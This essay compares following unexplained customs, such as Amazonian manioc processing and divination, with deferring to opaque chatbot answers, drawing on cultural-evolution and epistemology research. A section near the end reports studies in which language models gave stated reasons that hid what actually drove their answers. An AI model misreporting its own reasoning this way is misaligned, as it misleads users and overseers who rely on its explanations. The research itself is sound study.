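# Deferring to opaque AI outputs compared with deferring to unexplained custom

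## What it means to follow a custom or a machine without knowing why

To defer to a source is to believe or act on its guidance without checking the reasons behind it. Everyone does this. People defer to doctors and road signs, and much of what they do at home follows custom, the practices that earlier generations handed down, often without explaining why they work. Since late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, many people have also come to defer to chatbots, AI systems that answer questions in ordinary language.

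A cook in the Amazon spends several days scraping, grating, rinsing and boiling bitter manioc, a starchy root, because her mother and aunts did it that way. She cannot say what the rinsing is for, or whether the waiting could be shorter. A man in a city flat asks a chatbot how to cook dried kidney beans. The answer is to soak them overnight, throw the water away and boil them hard for ten minutes before turning the heat down. He follows the steps without knowing why they matter. Both procedures get rid of a poison, but neither person has checked that they do.

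Researchers in cultural evolution, which studies how beliefs and practices change as people copy one another, have argued that the cook is often wise to keep following a custom she can't explain. Does whatever excuses her also excuse the man who follows a machine without knowing why?

### Learning alone and learning from others

Individual learning means finding out what works by one's own trial, observation or reasoning, which takes time and can be dangerous. *Machine culture* (Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) mentions Thomas Edison, who tested over 6,000 materials to find a filament for his light bulb. Edison's failures took up his time, but a failed attempt at preparing bitter manioc can poison whoever eats it. Social learning means adopting what others do or say instead of finding out for oneself, which spares people these failures. It includes learning from things others have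 made, such as a printed recipe, as well as from watching them.

In critical social learning, a person copies a behaviour, judges the result, and learns individually if the behaviour proves wrong. This works well enough when the fault is noticeable right away, as with too much salt in a stew, but badly when the harm from a food appears late or in a form that nobody connects with it.

In August 2025, doctors published the case of a 60-year-old man who had replaced the salt in his diet with sodium bromide. According to Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*, he had read about the dangers of table salt (sodium chloride) and decided to cut out chloride. By his own account, ChatGPT told him that bromide could replace it, so he bought sodium bromide online and used it as his salt for three months. He went to an emergency department worried that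 a neighbour was poisoning him. His laboratory results were misleading at first because the bromide in his blood interfered with the chloride test and produced a falsely high reading. His doctors diagnosed bromism after consulting the medical literature and Poison Control.

The case is weaker evidence about chatbots than it looks. The doctors never saw the conversation. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, the answer included bromide and said that context matters, but gave no specific health warning. Nobody knows how close that answer is to what the man read. He also saw what he was doing as a personal experiment, inspired by having studied nutrition in college, so he was learning individually as well as deferring. And people who follow a chatbot's advice without harm rarely become case reports.

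In the 19th and 20th centuries, drug makers put bromide in sedatives, anticonvulsants and sleep aids. Chronic exposure turned out to cause bromism, and cases fell after US regulators removed several forms of bromide from over-the-counter medicines in the 1970s and 1980s. This is a small filtering history, a record of variants that people tried and then kept or dropped because of how users fared. The filtering took generations, and the people who used the sedatives in the meantime were also deferring.

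Where copying is accurate enough and people keep the better variants, improvements build up over generations. Researchers call this cumulative culture, and it can produce things well beyond what one person could work out in a lifetime, such as an ocean-going canoe or a planting calendar. Accuracy matters because, as Brinkmann and colleagues point out, a learner who sees a step wrongly or does not fully understand it may pass on a worse version, so a practice can decay or vanish.

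A practice that grew up like this need not make sense to the people who carry it on. A practice or output is causally opaque when its user cannot tell how or why it works, or which parts of it matter. Opacity depends on the user as well as the practice, since a food chemist could explain both the manioc and the beans. The cook cannot get an explanation from the people who taught her, because they did not know the reasons for the steps either. The man with the beans could ask the chatbot for its reasons and get a paragraph of them within seconds, but he would then be deferring to the explanation as well.

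### How a language model comes to give an answer

The chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that uses an enormous set of adjustable numbers to turn a stretch of text into probabilities for what comes next. Companies build these models in stages.

In pretraining, the model learns to predict text written mostly by people. Given a passage, it assigns probabilities to the next word (strictly, the next fragment of a word). A training routine compares these with the word that actually follows and adjusts the model slightly to make that word more likely. This is repeated across a collection of text that Brinkmann and colleagues put at hundreds of billions of words for some models in 2023. The resulting system continues text, so it may follow a question about beans with an answer or with three more questions about beans, as a quiz sheet would.

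Preference training, commonly called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), makes a language model behave like an assistant by adjusting it towards answers that people, or models standing in for them, rate more highly. Usually, the model writes several answers to one request and raters say which they prefer. Engineers use those choices to train a second model to predict ratings, then adjust the first until its answers score well. This stage therefore trains the model to win the raters' approval. Brinkmann and colleagues compare the model to a student who offers a range of solutions and the raters to teachers who pick the best.

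In reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, a program, proof checker or game result scores the answer, so raters' opinions aren't needed. For example, a model writes many attempts at a piece of code, a test suite runs them, and training makes attempts like the ones that passed more likely. The method's best-known successes are in board games. AlphaGo, a program for the game of Go, began by reproducing moves from a large database of human games and then improved by playing against itself. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with no human games and played 4.9 million games against itself in three days.

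The company then fixes the numbers, usually adds standing instructions and sometimes tools such as web search, and releases the system to the public. When the man types his question, the program computes probabilities for possible next fragments of text, picks a fragment partly by chance, adds it to the text, and repeats until the answer is complete. If he asks twice, he may get different wording and occasionally different advice.

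Finally, the company replaces the model with a newer version. It may have trained the old model further or started again from pretraining, but users often see only the same product under the same name. This can make it hard to tell later which version someone used. In the bromide case, the timeline narrowed the patient's version only to ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0.

### Machines as a source of culture

The most developed argument for comparing customs with software products comes from Brinkmann and colleagues, who study what they call machine culture, culture that machines mediate or generate. They start from the standard account that culture, like species, evolves through variation, transmission and selection. A population contains different practices or ideas (variation), individuals pass them on by social learning (transmission), and some become more common than others because people adopt them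 at different rates (selection). They argue that intelligent machines now alter all three processes.

The clearest evidence on variation comes from Go. In the second game of its 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played a 37th move that it estimated a human would choose about once in 10,000 times. Researchers later used a superhuman Go program to score decades of professional moves. They found that the quality of human play barely rose between 1950 and 2016, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's win. Part of the gain came from copying the machine, but players also began to make moves unlike both the old human ones and AlphaGo's. The scoring program belonged to the same family as AlphaGo, so the measure could favour play in the machine's style, but Go has winners and losers, which limits any such bias.

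Brinkmann and colleagues contrast language models sharply with AlphaGo because language models mainly learn to reproduce human cultural output. The contrast has softened since 2023, as developers train models more on tasks with checkable answers, but it still holds for much everyday advice. The instruction about the beans, for example, very probably comes from people who wrote down how to cook them.

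Chatbots can be seen mainly as a way of transmitting knowledge. In the study of cultural evolution, a "model" is the person a learner copies from, and chatbots now fill that role for many learners. Like a book, they store what people have recorded, and like a teacher, they can respond to the learner. Brinkmann and colleagues expect this to help preserve documented knowledge, but they also expect losses for languages and communities that supply little training text.

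Selection happens in several ways. Recommendation algorithms choose which posts and books people come across. Raters and users choose among machine behaviours, through preference training and through the market, where price and convenience count alongside usefulness. People also choose, task by task, whether to go to a machine or to a person. Selection in this sense means only that some things are adopted more than others, and people may adopt a thing because it is useful, because it is popular, or because it fits what they already do. A filtering history is narrower, because the thing survives or disappears according to how its users fared. Brinkmann and colleagues do not treat the two as the same, and they conjecture that adapting machines to human feedback could help spread highly believable myths. They call their list of effects tentative, and apart from a few cases such as Go, it still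 reads more as a research programme than as a body of findings.

Later writers have taken up the scheme. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) applies it to current generative systems and treats them as independent sources of innovation, which goes further than the 2023 paper did for language models. *The dynamics of cultural systems* (2026) describes these systems as products of cultural evolution that have also become agents in it. *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* (2026) uses "machine culture" in a different sense, to mean regularities in a model's output that arise from its training.

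### How far deference goes

Both the cook and the man with the beans defer, but deference comes in degrees. At the mild end, a person treats the guidance she receives as one piece of evidence and weighs it with everything else she knows. At the strong end, the guidance replaces her own judgement. Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, describes the two ends as two ways of regarding an expert. A jury treats an expert witness as an advisor. It hears the testimony, perhaps hears a rival expert, and reaches its own verdict. A driver who stops at a red light treats the law as an authority, and stops without weighing her hurry against the price of a ticket.

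The main argument for the strong end comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, and a made-up example shows how it works. Suppose a source is right on 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions, a layperson working alone is right on 60, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will agree and be right on 54 questions, and agree and be wrong on 4. On the other 42 they disagree, and there the source is right 36 times and the layperson 6. If she always follows the source, she gets 90 right. If she weighs each question herself and sides with the source in only half of the disagreements, with no ability to tell which half to choose, she gets 75, which is 15 fewer.

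Lackey grants that this argument is appealing but rejects its conclusion. The layperson would also score 90 if she kept her own reasons and gave the source's word enough weight to win every time, so the score does not show that she must discard them. She can do better by following the source except where she knows it is wrong. If she can spot even two of the six cases in which she is right and the source is not, she scores 92. Spotting them takes background knowledge, which full replacement sets aside. Lackey adds that a person who lets an authority's word replace all other evidence cannot notice when the authority's claims become outrageous. Her reply has critics. *Expertise and Authority* (2019), for example, defends an account of epistemic authority meant to escape her objections.

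What a layperson loses by deferring depends largely on the reasons they already have. Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, retells a story from the philosopher Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot carefully worked out a route and an altitude of 9,500 feet. His instructor, who knew the journey by heart, called the plan nonsense, ordered a different route at 5,500 feet, gave no reason and took off. Bocheński followed. His calculations may have been good, so something was lost if the instructor had never considered them. For Jäger, trusting someone means lowering one's guard, but not necessarily dropping it altogether. He also notes that people speak of traditions and instruments as having authority, though he thinks the authority of persons is probably more basic, because persons produce the traditions and instruments.

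*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) gives the fullest treatment of this scale for AI. Lange argues that a reliable system's output should add to the user's own reasons, not replace them. He recommends deferring by default and holding back in four situations: the question lies outside the domain in which people have validated the system, there is evidence of bias or repeated error, a comparably reliable human or machine disagrees, or the user has a reason that the system plausibly did not take into account. In the sodium bromide case, a pharmacist's objection would have been enough reason to hold back. In practice the rule is nearer the strong end of the scale than the label "contributory reason" suggests, because a user who sees none of the four warning signs simply does what the output recommends. But Lange reserves it for systems that have earned the standing of an authority, and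 he thinks few current ones have. Medical imaging tools that have gone through rigorous clinical validation come closest.

*How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) reports that users range from relying on AI as a tool to deferring to it almost completely. It cites an experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues in which people who followed AI recommendations without scrutiny made worse decisions than people who stayed engaged with the reasoning.

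The cook has less to stay engaged with, because nobody has given her reasons for the rinsing and she has none of her own against it. She does the same thing with the root whether she treats the custom as very weighty evidence or lets it replace her judgement. Several of the philosophers who oppose full replacement as a general rule allow it when a layperson is clueless and knows the source to be highly reliable. The cook meets the first condition, and the man with the beans nearly does. For both of them, the remaining question is how someone who cannot follow a source's reasons could know that the source is reliable.

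## The argument for following customs nobody can explain

A cook who does not know the reasons for a custom may still have grounds for trusting it if she knows something about how it reached her. Joseph Henrich, an anthropologist at Harvard, makes the best-known case for this in *The Secret of Our Success* (2016), with bitter manioc as his main example. The Scholar's Stage, a blog, reprints the book's central passages.

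### The shortcut that seems to work

In the Colombian Amazon, Tukanoan women scrape and grate bitter manioc roots, then wash them to separate the fibre, the starch and the liquid. They boil the liquid into a drink, but have to leave the fibre and starch to stand for two more days before baking and eating them. The procedure removes most of the cyanide that the roots would otherwise release, and it takes about a quarter of a woman's day.

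Henrich imagines a mother who wonders whether so much work is necessary. She decides that its purpose must be to remove the bitter taste, drops some steps, and finds that a much shorter process removes it. Even plain boiling reduces the bitterness and prevents the vomiting and diarrhoea of acute poisoning, and she has more time for her children. But boiling alone leaves enough cyanide in the bitter varieties that, years or decades later, her family develops chronic poisoning, which can cause a swollen neck or neurological problems.

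Her experiment was sensible, but she tested the taste, which was a poor guide to the poison. She had probably never seen cyanide poisoning, because the full procedure prevents it. When her relatives became ill, she would have had little reason to suspect a food they had all eaten for years without apparent harm.

According to Henrich, a whole people could solve a problem that none of its members could solve alone because they copied one another selectively. People pay attention to neighbours who seem healthy and successful. If one family happened to leave its starch standing for longer, its members would be slightly healthier, and others would copy its habits without knowing which one was responsible. After many generations, the thorough method would be normal.

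The spread of manioc in Africa was a rough test of how hard it is to work out a safe way to prepare the root. The Portuguese took the plant to West Africa at the beginning of the 17th century, but not the methods for preparing it. It spread quickly because it grows well in poor, dry soil. Hundreds of years later, chronic cyanide poisoning is still a serious health problem in Africa. Some groups there have developed effective methods, which are spreading slowly. Others do not process the root at all, or process it in a way that raises its cyanide content.

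Henrich tells this story to show how hard it is to work out the detoxification from scratch, and it supports his point. It also makes his argument harder to turn into advice. An African cook whose inherited method raises the cyanide content learned it from people she trusts, just as the Tukanoan cook did. Neither can see what her method does to the poison, but only the Tukanoan cook is right to rely on hers.

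### Six conditions

The two cooks differ in the history of their methods. *Bad Beliefs* (2022), the philosopher Neil Levy's defence of deference to custom, gives four conditions under which a practice should evolve to suit the people who use it. Versions of the practice must vary, some must be rewarded more than others, learners must inherit them, and the environment must stay stable for long enough. A learner deciding whether to defer needs two more conditions, making six in total. The practice must have evolved towards something she wants, and she must be unable to do better by herself.

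| Condition | What must be true | Bitter manioc in the Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Variation | People did it in different ways | Some households left out steps or added them |
| Consequence | How users fared affected which ways spread | Healthier families attracted more imitators |
| Time | There were enough rounds, in a stable setting, for slow harms to count | People have eaten the bitter root for thousands of years |
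| Fidelity | The practice reached the learner intact | Children learn the whole procedure from practised cooks |
| Shared interest | The practice was selected for something the learner wants | The cook and her family eat the food and want to stay well |
| No better judge | The learner could not do better alone | Taste misleads, and the harm takes years to appear |

Nobody recorded the households in the first two rows. Henrich infers them from how well the finished procedure fits the problem and from the absence of chronic cyanide poisoning among peoples who have long relied on bitter manioc.

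The conditions hold to different degrees, and a strong consequence can make up for a short time. Suppose that in every generation the users of a better method gain imitators at a rate higher by a fraction *s*. The odds of a household having the better method, which are the number of households with it divided by the number without it, are then multiplied by 1 + *s* each generation. For the method to spread from one household in ten to nine in ten, the odds must rise 81-fold, from 1/9 to 9. This takes about 11 generations, or less than 300 years, with an advantage of 50 per cent, and about 90 generations, or more than 2,000 years, with an advantage of 5 per cent. The numbers are invented, but they show why a slow, mild harm is much harder to eliminate than a quick, severe one.

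### Getting better without understanding

Many researchers doubt that people can develop good technology without knowing why it works. On the "cognitive niche" view, innovation depends on causal reasoning. Henrich and others defend a "cultural niche" view, on which small improvements accumulate over generations even when nobody understands why they work.

An experiment in Lille, published in 2019, compared the two. In it, 140 French university students had to make a wheel roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible by sliding a weight along each of its four spokes. Each weight had 12 possible positions, which makes 20,736 arrangements. The wheel's speed depended only on how close the weights were to the axle and whether the wheel's centre of mass was placed to give it a good start.

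The experimenters arranged the students in chains of five, with 14 chains in each of two treatments. Every student had five attempts and saw the wheel's speed after each one. The next student then received the last two arrangements and their speeds. Pay depended partly on how well the next student did, so nobody had a reason to leave them a bad wheel.

In the first treatment, the average speed on the last attempt rose from 123.6 metres per hour for the first student in the chain to 145.7 for the fifth, out of a possible maximum of about 154. The wheel's descent time fell from 29 seconds to just under 25. The experimenters then showed each student ten pairs of wheels and asked which wheel in each pair would be faster. The first students scored 4.60 on average and the fifth 4.47, so understanding stayed about the same even though the wheels got much faster. Random guessing would have given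 a score of a little over 3.

Students in the second treatment could also write down a short theory of what made the wheel fast and pass it to the next student. Their wheels improved at about the same rate as those in the other treatment, and their understanding barely changed along the chain. But the theories affected what students tried. Most theories were incomplete or wrong. Of the 56 students who inherited one, only 6 received a theory that covered both factors, and 18 received something irrelevant. Students who had been told that the weights should be near the axle mostly built compact, balanced wheels, so they rarely found out how well an unbalanced wheel could perform. They did better on questions about the factor in their theory and worse on questions about the other one. Students whose theory covered only the other factor showed the reverse pattern.

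This is good evidence that improvement does not require understanding, even in a task simple enough for understanding to be possible. It is weaker evidence about manioc, because the students got an exact score within seconds, while the cook gets no comparable feedback for decades. Most of the students also placed the weights in sensible regions from the start, so their intuitions probably sped up the improvement.

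Jacob Harris, Robert Boyd and Brian Wood studied the question in the field, as described in Arizona State University's *Researchers take aim at the evolution of traditional technologies* (2021). They interviewed 64 skilled bow-makers aged 15 to 77 among the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in northern Tanzania who get most of their meat with bows. Harris and Wood asked how small changes to a bow would affect the arrow's speed or the noise, for example whether a harder pull makes the arrow faster. They compared the answers with what engineers and experimenters know about bows.

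The bow-makers understood some of the trade-offs and got others wrong, and no group of experts stood out. Some design choices seemed to follow cultural norms instead of any attempt to improve performance. Interviews could underestimate what a man knows, since he may have practical knowledge that he can't put into an answer about brace height (the distance between string and bow). Still, boys start making bows at about three, and it is telling that older men gave no better answers than younger ones. Harris himself does not think the study settles the dispute for either side, since causal knowledge did seem to matter for some features of the bow.

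Causal reasoning also helps more when the object is simple. *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture* describes an experiment in which people made and improved baskets, and attributes much of their success to reasoning about cause and effect. People can often work out how someone made a basket by looking at it, but they cannot work out how someone detoxified a root that way.

### Customs that slip through

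Henrich's examples are persuasive but unrepresentative, because they are all customs that modern chemistry, medicine or statistics later found to work. The Scholar's Stage points out that many traditions may have accumulated at random, much like genetic drift, and that there is no way to tell these from the useful ones. It reads Henrich as support for Chesterton's fence, the rule that nobody should remove a custom before finding out what it is for, but his evidence cannot show what share of customs deserve that protection.

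Kantu farmers in Indonesian Borneo use divination to choose their garden plots, treating the species and calls of the birds they see as omens. Without the omens, they would tend to crowd into places where a neighbour had a good harvest, or where a flood had just happened, because they wrongly believe another flood is unlikely there. The omens scatter the plots almost at random, so one flood destroys fewer of them. Henrich notes that the practice spread among the region's rice farmers within 400 years, and that it is missing or weak among foragers, recent adopters of rice, and farmers who rely on irrigation. This pattern is better evidence that the omens help than a plausible story about a single tribe would be. A farmer who came to understand how the omens work might stop following them and lose the benefit.

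The Yi of south-western China mostly use divination to explain illness. A diviner drops an egg yolk into water, reads the bubbles and names an animal to sacrifice. If the client has doubts, a second diviner burns a sheep's shoulder blade and reads the cracks. When the sign is bad, the client repeats the process until a good one appears. Hong and Henrich (2021), in *The Cultural Evolution of Epistemic Practices*, report that 47 Yi adults estimated, on average, that divination and magic succeed 64 per cent of the time. Local doctors told the researchers that traditional healing often delays medical treatment until the illness is more dangerous, for example until appendicitis has become acute.

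Hong and Henrich think such beliefs survive partly because people hear too little about the failures. Diviners advertise their successes, believers overlook cases that do not fit, and a person who talks openly about a failed prediction may seem to be breaking a social norm. Suppose half of all patients recover with or without a sacrifice. Out of 100 sacrifices, 50 will appear to succeed. If 60 per cent of the failures go unreported, people hear about 50 successes and 20 failures, an apparent success rate of 71 per cent. In Hong and Henrich's simulations, where people learned from their own experience, from testimony and from what others did, this kind of underreporting led whole populations to overestimate how well a useless practice worked.

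Here the consequence condition fails even though variation, fidelity and centuries of time are all present. People compare diviners and drop the bad ones, but they rely on a faulty record. Hong and Henrich (2025), in *Instrumentality, empiricism, and rationality in Nuosu divination*, find that practitioners among the Nuosu, a Yi people, evaluate outcomes and refine their methods over time. Such refinement can make a ritual more convincing without making it better at finding the cause of an illness.

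Some customs help a group more than the individual who follows them. A household that shares its food in a famine may do worse than one that hides it, so copying successful neighbours will not spread the custom of sharing. It spreads if groups that share outlast or replace groups that do not, a process anthropologists call cultural group selection. Boyd and Richerson (2010) review the ideas behind it in *Transmission coupling mechanisms*, and *Can Group-Functional Behaviors Evolve by Cultural Group Selection* (1995) tests it empirically.

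Selection between groups is slow because each round requires groups to break up or lose their land. Suppose ten of 100 neighbouring groups have a useful custom. In each generation, five groups without the custom collapse, and groups with it take their place. Even then, going from 10 groups to 90 takes 16 generations, or 400 years. Real droughts and raids would also destroy some of the groups with the custom, so the spread would take longer.

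Few modern settings stay the same for 400 years. The Scholar's Stage gives the example of the demographic transition, the shift from large families and early death to small families and long lives. Each stage now lasts only two or three generations, so the rules about marriage and work that suited a grandmother may not suit her granddaughter. By the time people have settled on new rules, circumstances have changed again.

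The economist Robin Hanson argues more broadly, on his blog Overcoming Bias, that selection on customs has become very weak. Hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures merged into a few hundred national cultures, and elites then merged into a single world culture. Because of health, wealth and peace, cultures hardly ever die. The main selection pressure left is the difference in birth rates between cultures, which takes centuries to have an effect. Meanwhile the world economy doubles in less than 20 years, and activists push for cultural changes that have little to do with survival. Hanson calls the result cultural drift. He also says, in the post *Abstraction Worsens Drift*, that modern people have become less willing to follow rituals when they don't see the reason for them.

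If Hanson is right, variation, consequence and time have all weakened at once. But his argument relies heavily on competition between whole cultures. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, a summary of a talk he gave in 2024, lists as an early premise that evolution between cultures matters more than evolution within them. Methods of cooking or building can improve within one culture, as people copy whoever does them best. According to *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, Hanson accepts that conditions still look good for some types of behaviour. Modern societies also have filters that do not depend on a culture dying out, such as the regulators who acted against bromide.

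A custom can also be lost or damaged as it is passed on. Indigenous Americans cooked maize with wood ash, lime or ground seashells, which releases niacin, a vitamin the body cannot otherwise absorb from maize. Europeans adopted the crop without this treatment, and pellagra, a disease that can end in dementia and death, broke out in Italy, Spain and later the southern United States. Doctors suspected contaminated grain, but researchers traced the disease to a deficient diet in the 1910s and identified niacin as the missing vitamin only in 1937. A community can lose its own customs too. Levy describes how an epidemic in the 1820s killed many older Polar Inuit, and with them the knowledge of how to build kayaks. The survivors needed kayaks and had related skills but could not reinvent the craft, and the group shrank for decades until it relearned it from other Inuit around 1862.

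Even a custom that has passed through every filter may serve someone other than the person who follows it. Commanders in ancient Greece could use divination to motivate or manipulate their soldiers, which worked only because most soldiers believed in it. Divination succeeded in the sense that armies kept using it, but a soldier sent into a bad battle had different interests from his general. Ordinary people can also use custom for their own ends, as when farmers in late imperial China used geomancy, the reading of lucky and unlucky features in the land, as a legal argument against foreign railways. Levy adds that people's habit of copying the successful lets advertisers exploit them by putting a famous athlete next to a watch.

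What helps a custom spread can also conflict with the interests of the people who follow it. Nautilus' *The Secret of Our Evolutionary Success Is Faith* quotes Henrich's conclusion that faith in one's cultural inheritance "often favors greater survival and reproduction". Most people want to survive, but not everyone wants as many children as possible. A custom could spread because it produces large families, even if it makes the women who follow it miserable.

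### How much deference the argument justifies

Levy concludes from cases like manioc and maize that deference is the appropriate attitude to a practice that has built up over generations and includes steps whose purpose is obscure. He thinks analysing such a practice is dangerous, though tinkering may be worthwhile when an innovation is within one person's grasp. He even defends overimitation, the human habit of copying steps that seem to do nothing, because a learner cannot tell in advance which steps are useless. Similarly, a biologist following an established protocol often does not know why a sample must spend a certain time in the centrifuge, and rarely has a reason to spend money finding out.

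He then extends the argument from practices to beliefs. Laypeople can usually recognise the markers of expertise, such as a professor's post, but they are bad at judging whether the expert is right, and are likely to lose knowledge if they try. So Levy thinks it is rational to defer, relatively unquestioningly, to the people one's community treats as authorities. He thinks this holds even for someone who comes to believe that the earth is a few thousand years old because their community has the wrong authorities. His remedy is to clean up the sources that people rely on.

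Simpson and Handfield (2025), in *Against Radical Epistemic Environmentalism*, agree with Levy about cleaning up the sources but reject his account of rationality. They reuse his example of Burke and Wills, who tried to cross Australia in the 19th century. When the explorers ran short of food, the Yandruwandha people gave them cakes made from a plant called nardoo. The explorers then refused further help, made the cakes themselves without first roasting the seeds, and did not get enough nourishment. The only member of the party who survived had gone back to the Yandruwandha for help. Levy takes this as a warning against relying on one's own reasoning. Simpson and Handfield reply that the explorers deferred all the time, for example to the people who taught them navigation. In their view, the explorers' mistake was to defer only to their own group, and a rule that tells people to trust their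 in-group's authorities would not have saved them.

Their other main example is a member of a doomsday cult. The leader is clever and respected, and has predicted that the world will end on a certain day. When the day passes, he gives an explanation and a new date. An outsider who seems equally credible tells the follower that she has joined a cult. She cannot check the leader's astronomy, and he still has all his social markers of authority. Yet she can see that something is wrong with his account, and surely she ought to stop believing him. Simpson and Handfield think that people make judgements like this fairly often, and get them right fairly often. Levy could answer that people also get them wrong. The disagreement is largely about how well laypeople make these judgements, and neither side's examples can settle that.

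The six conditions help to show where Levy's extension goes wrong. Cooks who prepared manioc badly had sicker families, but a person who is mistaken about the age of the earth farms, eats and raises children much like anyone else, so centuries of such belief would leave no filtering history. The cult leader's prophecy was tested and failed. Levy's case for deferring to the Tukanoan method is strong because people who used other methods had worse results, and most podcasters and preachers have no comparable record.

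Simpson and Handfield add that a community needs both people who copy and people who question. They compare this to the well-known problem of how a learning algorithm should divide its effort between using what has already been learned and trying something new. The right balance depends on what everyone else is doing. In a village full of experimenters, a cook does well to copy. But if everybody copies, variation disappears, and the custom stops improving until someone risks doing it differently.

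## How customs are opaque and how AI systems are opaque

Neither the Tukanoan cook nor the man with the beans knows why their steps work, and much of the case for treating them alike depends on that. But people fail to understand a practice for several reasons, and whether anybody could explain it to them depends on the reason.

### Why customs go unexplained

The cook knows she is preparing the root to make it fit to eat. She is missing only an explanation of how the steps do this. A chemist with a laboratory could provide one, and she might then learn which steps she could safely shorten.

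In other cases people are mistaken about what a practice does for them. Naskapi hunters in Labrador used to heat a caribou's shoulder blade over coals and read the cracks and burnt spots as a map of where to hunt. In a passage reprinted in University of Notre Dame's *How should people approach traditions?*, Henrich suggests that this, like the Kantu farmers' bird omens, may have helped by making the choice nearly random, so that the caribou could not learn which places to avoid. In *Tradition and invention*, Jagiello, Heyes and Whitehouse (2022) separate the function that people attribute to a practice from the function that explains why it lasts, which usually takes an outsider with a theory to find.

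A custom can also continue after people forget how it began. Jagiello and colleagues retell the story of Sylvia, who always cut both ends off a ham before roasting it because her mother had done so. Years later her mother saw her do it and asked what she was doing. Her mother had cut the ends off because the family's old roasting tin was too small for a whole ham. Sylvia could learn this from her mother only while her mother was alive.

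Some knowledge is never put into words. A baker may judge by touch that her dough is ready without being able to say what she feels, so an apprentice learns more by kneading than by asking her. Jagiello and colleagues note that familiar routines become part of procedural memory, the memory for how to do things, and that people then seldom ask themselves why they follow those routines.

Ritual is harder to classify. When two anthropologists asked Jain worshippers in India why they place a flower on an idol, some said it helped spiritual knowledge blossom, and others said the scent made worship more pleasant. Some said it meant nothing and was simply what Jain worshippers do.

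Jagiello and colleagues explain such answers by proposing that people learn from others in two ways. A learner who takes the instrumental stance expects each step to contribute to a result in a way somebody could discover. A new driver doesn't know what the gear stick does inside the car, but she assumes that a mechanic knows. A learner who takes the ritual stance assumes that at least some steps have no such explanation. She copies the details closely and is rewarded with belonging. Someone who asks what physical cause makes a chess bishop move diagonally has misunderstood chess, and asking about the mechanism of the flower is much the same mistake.

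Jagiello and colleagues describe an experiment in which children aged three to six watched an animation of moving shapes and then saw a person perform a series of actions. The children copied the actions most exactly when the animation had shown some shapes shutting another out and the actions had ended with every object back where it started, leaving no visible result. This pattern is consistent with the idea that people copy pointless-looking actions to fit in, though Jagiello and colleagues admit that general anxiety might also have produced it.

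Two learners can take different stances toward the same act. Someone who has never heard of electricity may think that flicking a light switch is a ritual. *Evaluating ritual efficacy* (Legare and Souza, 2012) nevertheless calls rituals "irretrievably causally opaque", because nobody expects the act to produce its outcome through ordinary physical causes. Two later papers disagree. *Beyond (Irresolvable) Causal Opacity* argues that magic is practical problem-solving for the people who use it, and *Causal Opacity or Causal Translucence?* argues that religious ritual also involves limited causal intuitions.

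Legare and Souza's own results give the critics some support. They studied *simpatias*, Brazilian household remedies for troubles ranging from asthma to infidelity. In one, a person looking for a partner stabs a banana tree four times at midnight and reads an initial in the sap that drips onto folded paper. They wrote pairs of remedies that differed in a single feature and asked people how well each would work. Across three studies with 162 Brazilians and a fourth with 68 people in the United States, judgements depended on how often the remedy repeated an action, how many steps it had and whether it included a religious image. So people do reason about causes in ritual, but they use cues that have little to do with whether a remedy works.

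The feeling that an elaborate procedure must be effective is an unreliable guide to which customs to follow. It would help a cook preparing manioc, because the safe method is long and has repeated steps, but it would mislead someone following a ritual that involves stabbing a banana tree. Legare and Souza did not test chatbots, but a chatbot will write out a long list of numbered steps for almost anything, and people may well find its answers more convincing for the same reason.

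### What is hidden in an AI system

In a 2016 paper on machine learning, Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity. A company may keep its program secret, people may lack the training to understand it, or the program may work in a way that does not fit human reasoning. An expert with full access to the program would still face the third problem.

Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, distinguishes three things that expert might want to know: which algorithm the program follows, how the code carries it out, and what happened in one run on particular hardware and data. Knowing one does not guarantee knowing the others. Physicists at the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, have to discard all but about 100 of the 600 million collisions they detect each second. Some were dismayed at the idea of giving this job to a deep-learning program,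 because nobody could reconstruct why it had discarded a particular collision.

Chatbots are opaque at each of Creel's levels. The engineers know how the model was trained, but not the procedure that training produced for answering questions, even though they can print out every number in the model. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what the numbers do, have explained parts of the computation with considerable effort. The company could record everything that went into a single run, but the user can't see that record, and neither could the doctors in the sodium bromide case.

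Companies also decide how much to disclose about training. A company could publish the list of texts it trained a model on and the instructions it gave to raters, but doing so might help competitors or invite lawsuits. The instructions would be especially useful to someone deciding whether to defer, because they are direct evidence of whether the training served the user's interests.

Some AI systems give no reasons for their outputs. A program that examines photographs of the retina, for example, may return only a probability of disease. A user can ask a chatbot for reasons and get them, but those reasons may have had nothing to do with the answer. Researchers call stated reasons faithful when they reflect what produced the output.

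Researchers usually test a model's explanation of its answer by planting a cause and checking whether the explanation mentions it. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions whose correct option was always (A). The models then tended to choose (A) on new questions, and gave plausible reasons that almost never mentioned the pattern. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested "reasoning" models, which write out long working before they answer. They added hints to the questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's working mentioned it about 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1's about 39 per cent. Newer models have since replaced both, so these rates may be out of date.

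Another Anthropic team looked inside a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, while it added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the rough size of the sum and another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the method taught in school, adding the units and carrying the one. This is what one would expect if the model learned to explain arithmetic from people's explanations but learned to do it in some other way.

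People's explanations of their own behavior should be tested in the same way. Jagiello and colleagues propose varying the cues that make learners copy closely, asking the learners why they copied as they did, and checking whether their answers match the cues. A poor match would suggest that the learners made up their reasons afterwards.

Mann, Crook and colleagues argue in *Sources of Opacity in Computer Systems* (2023) that the best remedy for opacity depends on its source. The best remedy for a custom's opacity also depends on its source.

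| Source of opacity | Who could lift it | At what cost | Does asking "why?" help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Customs** | | | |
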